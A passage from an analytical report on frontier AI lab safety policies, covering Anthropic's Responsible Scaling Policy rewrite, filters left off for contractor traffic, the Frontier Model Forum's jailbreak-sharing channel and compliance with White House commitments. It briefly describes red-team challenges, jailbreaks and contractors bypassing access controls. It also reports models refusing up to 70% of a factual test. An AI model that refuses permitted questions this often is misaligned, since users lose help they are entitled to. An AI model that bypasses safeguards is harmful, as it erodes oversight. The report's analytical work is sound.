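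The Seoul pledge is nonetheless one of the best examples of a coalition changing what companies publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge did not cause those. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Six companies acting independently would probably not have published in the same month. Meeting the deadline did not guarantee a good framework, however, and xAI's was a draft that applied only to models it had not yet developed.

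### From promise to law

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for companies to meet binding duties under the AI Act.

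All three require companies to produce a kind of document that no lab had published before September 2023, so a nonprofit's proposal became a legal requirement in about two years. Anthropic believes the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform these rules, and Williams and Freund go further, calling the frameworks a foundation for them. The rules resemble the frameworks closely enough to make this credible.

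The American laws include the duty to publish but not the pause. In California, a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. But the developer chooses the framework's thresholds and safeguards, and it can legally weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The European code is stricter. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable under criteria set in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Although each company writes its own criteria, the code keeps a form of the pause, and a regulator oversees it.

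Anthropic now addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing the framework that regulators hold it to.

### The bioweapon filters

Anthropic switched on its safeguards against biological weapons, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with its policy. It has an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports the claim.

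Anthropic published a plan for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it activated them. The plan included real-time filters on messages and answers, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a process for responding quickly when somebody found a way around the filters. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a prototype, and four of the 339 people who took part got past all eight levels of the test. An early version of the filters needed almost a quarter more computing than running the model alone.

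None of this shows what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Dario Amodei had warned the US Senate about AI and biological weapons two months before the policy appeared, so the company might well have built filters anyway. The policy probably had more influence on the timing, because it made the filters a condition of the launch. OpenAI applied its own framework in July 2025, treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and adding safeguards as a precaution. It may have been following Anthropic, or its models may have reached the same level at about the same time.

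Anthropic made the security half of the requirement easier to meet just before it took effect. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack would more likely come from one of many users who had got around the filters than from one of the few employees able to steal a model. This is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier, because such a late change makes it hard to know whether the company could have met the original standard.

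In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much worse problem. From May 2025 until April 2026, its filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with screening that could not stop even the less skilled attackers the policy addresses. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so nobody was reviewing the conversations either.

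Anthropic later had one of its models search the affected conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it also thinks other gaps of this kind have become more likely.

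In a separate incident, a few contractors used a security flaw to access models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, which was exposed without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic blocked this access the day it learned of it.

During those eleven months, a study that scored companies on their publications would have given Anthropic full marks. The filters were off because of a badly designed setting, and the company had no visible motive for leaving them off. A policy can make a company build a safeguard without ensuring that it is turned on everywhere.

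### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic had revised its policy three times before it dropped the pause. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. Anthropic had a sensible reason for each change, but most of them loosened the policy, and companies usually find sensible reasons to loosen rules they write for themselves.

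Version 3.0, a complete rewrite led by Holden Karnofsky, took effect on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director who had joined Anthropic the year before, had been one of the main advocates of if-then commitments. He called the move away from an implied unilateral pause the biggest change in the new version.

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against biological weapons. But the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights at higher levels of capability, and that is now only a recommendation. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

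The company defends this with an argument about collective action:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.
3. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence policy.
4. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

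Anthropic adds that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could not persuade others that a model was dangerous while it was unsure itself.

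Another reason is that if a company must pause when a model crosses a threshold, it has a strong motive to decide that none has. Williams and Freund report that this was part of Anthropic's reasoning, and it is probably the best argument for the rewrite, because a company that can admit a danger without having to stop may be more honest about it.

The collective action argument for changing the policy in 2026 is weaker than it looks. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen". The argument also depends on a pause achieving little beyond letting rivals get ahead. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. Any lab that thinks it is more careful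 than one of its rivals can make the same argument, and most labs probably do think so.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, keep the promise and use an escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because it was honest, and they had never thought a pause likely. But they also wanted Anthropic to promise things within its own power, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. They added that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

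Some harsher critics felt that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding and had not corrected them, a complaint that Williams and Freund partly accept. The Center for AI Safety's organisers cited the dropped pause in November when they declared Anthropic unsafe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes the failure as a lesson about commitments in general. He now expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. Deciding in advance was meant to stop people from making excuses under pressure to release, and he concludes that "our civilization seems to lack this technology".

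Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. An if-then commitment is useful because the company keeps it even when doing so looks unwise. If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic was never likely to pause, the staff, officials and other labs who took the 2023 policy as a model were relying on a commitment the company would probably have broken.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and its riskier internal ones, gives an overall judgement of the danger, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by claiming that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request an outside review.

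METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this section of the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The report also missed the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating of biological risk from very low to low.

The August report was much more useful. The public knows about the missing filters because Anthropic disclosed them there, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz had doubted the reports would be worth much but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet. The trust had not yet requested an outside review of either report, although METR examined parts of both.

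Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as ambitious but not binding. One goal was to become better at bypassing its own biological filters than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated attack system with the results of bounties it had run since April. So a target with no penalty can still lead to real work. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. It also had a technical plan in mind before it set the target, and goals like this work best for things a company already wants to do.

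### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic was not the only lab to make its safeguards depend on what others did.

| Policy | How rivals' behaviour affects the lab's safeguards | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It may loosen them in an "extreme emergency" | For example, a reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It may lower them if a rival is passing a threshold without equivalent protection | It also presses the US government to act |
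| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not adopt the protections in its framework if other developers do not adopt similar ones | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower them if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection | It announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It will raise them if its rivals have strong protection, or if it has a clear lead | It has strong or clear evidence about those rivals |

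OpenAI's clause has the best conditions of those that let a lab lower its safety standards, because it requires a public announcement and sets a minimum. But that minimum depends on the least careful serious competitor. If several labs may each lower their standards to just above the worst of the others, one careless lab can lead them all to do so. Google DeepMind's clause is so general that an outsider could hardly tell when the company had used it.

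Anthropic's current policy reverses the burden of proof. Under the 2024 version, the company started from strong safeguards and needed a reason involving its rivals to lower them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and must raise them only if it has evidence about its rivals. Labs know little about each other's unreleased models or internal security, so a lab will usually stay at the level where it starts. Two careful labs that could not see each other's work would both have kept the stronger safeguards under the old rule, but under the new one both could keep the weaker safeguards, each waiting for proof about the other.

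Another clause in the new policy works in the other direction. It commits Anthropic to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. Williams and Freund think this supports a race to the top and want other companies to copy it. The clause would help with easy improvements, such as a better filter that a rival has described publicly, but much less with difficult ones, because Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

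Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had written their clauses about rivals a year earlier, so they had less need of an excuse. OpenAI had also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in April 2025. If one lab's wording influenced another's, Anthropic's broader escape clause of October 2024 is a likelier source than version 3.0, because it came before both companies' clauses. Labs may have learned from each other how to write exceptions as well as safeguards.

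Anthropic's change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which it had signed. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic stresses that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks that wise, and would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

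### The threshold that Anthropic met

Anthropic redefined two important thresholds in 2026 as its models came close to them. One concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Until May it covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could manage without one of the few hundred leading specialists. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may significantly help such people but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording better fits the danger it has in mind, while Mowshowitz worries that it covers only one way a model could help.

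The other threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the threshold and the duty attached to it, and kept only a higher threshold.

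A company can meet the higher threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could double the pace of progress in AI. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if a lab achieves that in one year. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

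Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI does a great deal of the research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of AI rapidly improving itself, which has "proven difficult to operationalize". That is a fair explanation, since nobody had needed to measure this before, but the company was still changing the definition while it was being held to it.

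On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus for the company's planned share sale, but no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. Eight days earlier, the prospectus had warned only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies are legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law may have contributed more than the safety policy to the prompt disclosure.

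The determination rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is a good feature, since evidence of faster research arrives only after the research has happened. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which the company had METR leave out of its published assessment.

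Under the policy in force until February, a model that accelerated research this much would have required, at a minimum, security against state-level thieves. If Anthropic could not provide that security, it would have had to pause unless it used the clause about rivals. Under the current version, the company plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from employees or from its own models. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough checks on how its models behave. These measures are useful, and some may protect people better than a pause that Anthropic would have found a reason to avoid, but none of them requires the company to delay a model.

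Version 3.4 does require a delay if Anthropic is about to develop a model that crosses this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic is unlikely ever to have such evidence about OpenAI or Google. The policy also requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has concluded that it met the threshold but has not named a current model that crosses it, so it could argue that the review requirement does not yet apply. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the page still listed version 3.4 as the newest.

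## What does the Frontier Model Forum do for its members?

The Frontier Model Forum gives a few AI labs a confidential way to exchange safety information. Anthropic now promises to strengthen some of its safeguards if it learns that its rivals have strong ones, but labs know little about each other's unreleased models. The Forum also publishes technical guidance and pays for outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023, days after making their commitments to the White House. According to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023), they pledged to share best practices with each other, lawmakers and researchers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

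### Members, board and money

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies with frontier models, a record of safety work and an intention to contribute. The safety criterion is easier to meet than it sounds. A company must have a review process that "may lead to" delaying a release, but it can qualify without ever having delayed one. It must also support outside evaluations, but the Forum does not specify how many or how thorough they should be.

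The Forum has published no procedure for fining, suspending or expelling a member. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and kept its membership. It probably still met the membership criteria, because it can still choose to delay a model, but this means a company can give up its strongest safety commitment without risking its membership.

The Frontier Model Forum probably has six members. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six, and Chris Meserole, who has directed the Forum since October 2023, named the same six in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's home page named only the four founders in August 2026, but it is probably out of date, since it was still promoting a technical report from April 2025. In November Amazon endorsed a new Forum document and Meta did not, but that is only weak evidence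 that Meta has left. Musk's xAI and all the Chinese developers are not members.

Each member has one seat on the board. At least four of the six directors listed in the annual report work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, has the job closest to safety. Judging by their titles, none of the six appears to run the training or testing of models. These directors are well placed to explain the labs to governments, but they would have to persuade colleagues to change how a lab builds its models.

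The Frontier Model Forum's board has no outsiders, unlike the Partnership on AI's, where nonprofits hold half the seats. The founders had planned to allow some outside influence through an advisory board, which they promised in the Forum's *Our purpose* would have "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". Reuters (2023) reported in October 2023 that it would be set up in the coming months. The Forum now describes its governance as a director and a board of members' representatives, with no advisory board.

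Member fees pay for the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. The 2024 figure was less than a quarter of what the Partnership on AI took in that year. Six members would have paid an average of about $500,000 each in 2025, a trivial sum for any of them. An organisation of this size can bring experts together and write reports, but it could hardly inspect six of the world's largest AI developers, even if they allowed it.

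### What the guidance settles

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. For example, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) came out of discussions among experts from the member companies, all of which have published safety frameworks that cover cyberattacks.

The members agree on the two abilities that matter most. A model needs closer examination or stronger safeguards if it can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Most frameworks define the danger by what a model can do, which is a compromise between two other measures. The computing power that went into a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while the probability and severity of harm are what people care about but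 are very hard to estimate reliably.

The Forum leaves the meaning of "significantly" to each company. It admits that this makes safety standards hard to compare and suggests that members might agree on a definition later. Their existing thresholds differ a good deal:

| Company | What a model must be able to do to cross the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help, beyond what public tools offer, in finding valuable new security flaws and automating their exploitation |
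| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploit critical new flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread economic damage through scams |

Suppose a model helps a computer science student find and exploit new flaws in software that a few hospitals use, but cannot break into a well-protected company by itself. It would probably cross Amazon's threshold, but it would not clearly cross any of Meta's three. Both companies could follow the Forum's guidance and still treat the model differently.

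The guidance also leaves open how much evidence a company needs before it decides that a model has crossed a threshold, and how test scores translate into real danger. The frameworks generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced hackers, which is a serious gap given that the Forum acknowledges these may be the people most able to cause great harm. Meserole told Congress that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used advanced AI agents in their operations.

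Earlier Frontier Model Forum reports have similar limits. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) leaves open how much risk is acceptable for a model's benefits, because this "requires inclusive public discourse". That is a fair reason for six companies not to decide the question together, but until that discourse happens, each company still decides for itself. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards that members use or are researching, mainly those built into models and the systems around them. It leaves out organisational security and risk management, which are closer to what went wrong when Anthropic's bioweapon filters stayed off for contractors.

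The Forum claims in its annual report to have played "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks", but the dates don't support much of this. It published its first brief on the components of such frameworks in November 2024, more than a year after METR proposed them. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists non-members with such policies, including Magic and Naver. Members would almost certainly have written frameworks without the Forum. The Forum's reports may have helped them use similar terms and borrow each other's methods, which makes it easier for outsiders to see where they disagree.

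### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for independent research. It is now a $12 million initiative, and its philanthropic donors include Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor. The fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge and detecting deceptive behaviour. In November 2025 it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, adding work on cybersecurity and AI agents.

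One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that now evaluates Anthropic's models, produce the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, are about solving practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. This knowledge is more worrying than what textbooks contain, because someone trying to make a dangerous virus would probably need help when an experiment failed. SecureBio reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test.

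Any member could have paid for such a test on its own, since the first round's grants averaged only about $333,000. But every lab can use a good test once it exists, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A joint fund is one sensible solution. Philanthropists also pay for tests, and the fund relies partly on their money.

The fund has also become less independent of the labs. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed it at first, but in June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then. Researchers who want to show that a lab's model is dangerous may now be applying to an organisation whose board includes that lab.

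### A private channel between rivals

When a lab discovers a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards, the same trick may work on a competitor's model, and anyone the lab blocks can try it there. Publishing the trick would warn the competitor but also teach it to attackers. If the lab keeps quiet, the competitor may learn of the problem only after someone has used the trick. The lab can use a confidential channel to warn the competitor without informing attackers.

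In March 2025, twenty months after the Forum's launch, its members signed an agreement to share information about three things: threats from attackers, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities are flaws in models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used this exchange to develop guidance on how models should answer questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, along with data for testing the answers. The Forum planned to share more about this work later in the year and to try exchanging information with companies that aren't members. Including them would be valuable because an attacker can choose any lab's model.

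The channel is the best candidate for something the Forum has given members that they could not have produced alone, because a lab depends on its rivals to warn it about what only they know. Labs could make separate agreements, but six companies would need 15 to connect every pair. A single agreement also lets them settle the confidentiality rules once.

Outsiders cannot tell how much good the exchange does. Felstead found "very few public details" about how it worked, and the later update adds little that anyone could check. The Forum writes that the information has supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it does not describe any flaw that a lab fixed after a warning. Some secrecy is necessary, because the details would help attackers and might expose trade secrets. But the Forum could, without revealing any jailbreaks, publish the number of warnings each year and how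 often recipients acted on them.

The agreement is also narrower than the founders intended, because the Frontier Model Forum had a mandate to share information with governments and civil society as well as within the industry. None of the three categories requires a lab to tell its rivals how well it protects its own models, which Anthropic would need to know before raising its safeguards to match theirs.

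### Why agreeing to slow down is legally risky

Labs face less legal risk when they warn each other about a dangerous model than when they agree to delay one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the more forgiving "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

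Felstead applies these rules to four versions of a coordinated pause, which Alaga and Schuett had proposed in 2023:

| Version | How it would work | Legal risk for the labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because the labs have made no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a restriction of output |
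| Shared auditor | Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause if its own or another lab's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the labs' defence |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires labs to pause | None under competition law |

Even OpenAI's charter could create an antitrust problem. In it, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and a court might see the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

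A reassuring letter from one government agency would not remove the antitrust risk, because the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring cases. Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, and Meserole asked Congress in June 2026 for clearer rules on what security information companies may share. He said he was not lobbying for particular policies. The Forum says its own channel has legal safeguards to ensure that members comply with competition law.

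Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, and an agreement among labs to pause could break competition law. A lab that wants the industry to slow down therefore has a strong reason to ask for a law. But a lab that doesn't want to slow down can use competition law as an excuse, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cyber abilities. Without one, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, and a security team could spend a week on a harmless jailbreak while a dangerous one waits. Ferreira (2026) reported on the proposal on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes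 the framework as preliminary and invites comments until 21 December. The Forum plans to test whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

Anthropic had published a draft scale with the same basic structure in July. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it was writing the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its cybersecurity programme, so a scale would probably have existed without the Forum. But OpenAI publicly supports the Forum's version, and it might have been reluctant to adopt a scale with a competitor's name on it. Its support is useful because a shared scale does little good if labs keep using their own.

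The scale may also help outsiders who test the models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that labs listen to his nonprofit, FAR.AI, but dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. An agreed rating would make disputes about seriousness easier to settle. The Forum announced no deadlines for repairs, so labs would still decide when to make them.

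### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic, both Forum members, have shown that labs can cooperate more openly outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Each lab could therefore try tests that the other had not designed its models to pass.

Each company's results included useful criticism of the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, although it thought o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on most of its tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced false statements but made the models less helpful. Readers could compare the two companies' accounts, which they cannot do with information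 shared through the Forum's channel.

Felstead points out an important limit of the exercise, which is that the labs tested only models they had already released. A rival's warning would be more valuable before a launch, when the developer could still delay it, but labs are reluctant to show competitors their unreleased work. Felstead thinks direct relationships between labs could lead to deeper cooperation and binding commitments, with bodies like the Forum helping on general principles. The 2025 exercise suggests that direct cooperation can be more informative, but it was a pilot between two willing companies, and neither had promised to change a model because of what the other found.

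### A body run by the companies it advises

The Forum's members fund it, govern it and supply much of the expertise for its guidance. Critics therefore have good reason to doubt that it will ask its members to do anything burdensome. If guidance depends on agreement among the members, it will tend to include what all of them already do and leave the rest for further research. The open questions in the cyber report fit this pattern, although many of them are hard scientific questions that an independent body could not have answered either.

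The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. This criticism covers xAI as well as Forum members, so the Forum did not create these weaknesses. But after three years of work on frameworks, it hasn't removed them from its members' policies, even if members score better than other companies on some measures of disclosure.

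A defender of the Forum could fairly reply that the members' staff know more than almost anyone about testing and protecting frontier models, and that they would speak less freely if the Forum were also judging them. Companies may share an embarrassing flaw only because they trust that nobody will punish them for it. This is a good reason to keep the warning channel separate from enforcement, but then some other body has to enforce the standards. Three of the Forum's founders seem to accept this, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards authority, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

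## Do coalition members keep safety promises better than other companies?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum publish more evidence of keeping their safety promises than other companies do. It is much less clear that they behave better, or that joining the Forum explains the difference. The best evidence concerns the promises companies began making to the Biden White House in July 2023.

### The White House commitments

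The first seven signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The three-page text contains eight commitments, and the White House created no way to check whether companies kept them. Some parts are fairly specific, such as including AI systems in existing bug bounty programmes. Others, such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", are so broad that almost any large company could say it was keeping them.

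The two main rounds of signers also agreed to slightly different terms. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. A first-round signer could therefore argue that its promises didn't apply to a new model that fell short of the July threshold.

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out who kept these promises. They assessed 16 companies on 30 indicators each, which required 480 judgements. Two of the four researchers scored every one independently, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scorers evidently often read the same promise differently. They attributed much of the disagreement to the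 vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the whole membership of the Forum at the time. No other company scored higher than IBM's 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. The study's indicator scores give these averages for each commitment:

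| Commitment | Indicators | Forum members | Other signers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team models before release | 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 83% | 35% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 44% | 10% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 75% | 10% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 100% | 88% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 81% | 54% |
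| Research risks to society | 4 | 75% | 43% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 50% | 27% |

All 16 companies got the point for describing what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but none got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI ranked first but missed the point for describing its model's limitations, which Adobe, IBM and Nvidia all got.

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The higher one includes full marks that the scorers gave Palantir by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%, the figure in the abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. Leaving Palantir out gives 18%, so 17% is the better guide. The default marks also account for the whole 10% in the table for companies outside the Forum, since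 the other nine published too little to earn any points for security.

### What remains of the 34-point gap

Part of the gap between members and other companies arises because membership itself earns points. One indicator gives a point for sharing non-public information with other companies, and another gives a point for belonging to a restricted forum whose members exchange information about risks. All six Forum members got both points, and the scoring notes for Amazon and Anthropic cite their membership as the reason. Among the other ten companies, three got the first point and one got the second. Without these two indicators, members average 72.6% and the others 42.1%, so the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30.

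The scorers may also have been generous with those two points, because the Forum's members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off date. They may well have warned each other informally before then, but they had no formal channel.

The four indicators for labelling AI-generated audio and images, by contrast, narrow the gap between members and non-members, because companies whose models produce neither, such as Anthropic and Salesforce, got full marks by default. Leaving them out as well widens the gap again to about 33 points, so the scoring rules account for only a little of the difference.

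A more serious doubt is what the points mean. The widest gap in the table is in rewards for reporting flaws, where members averaged 75% and other companies 10%. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Its source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed labs for the website AI Lab Watch. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave all four companies the point for including AI systems in their bounties.

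Both judgements are defensible, because the commitment does not specify which flaws a company must pay people to find. A programme would arguably comply if it paid people who found leaks of users' chats but not people who got a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Members' biggest lead over other companies is therefore on a promise they could keep without making their models much safer.

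### Inflection, Apple and the other explanations

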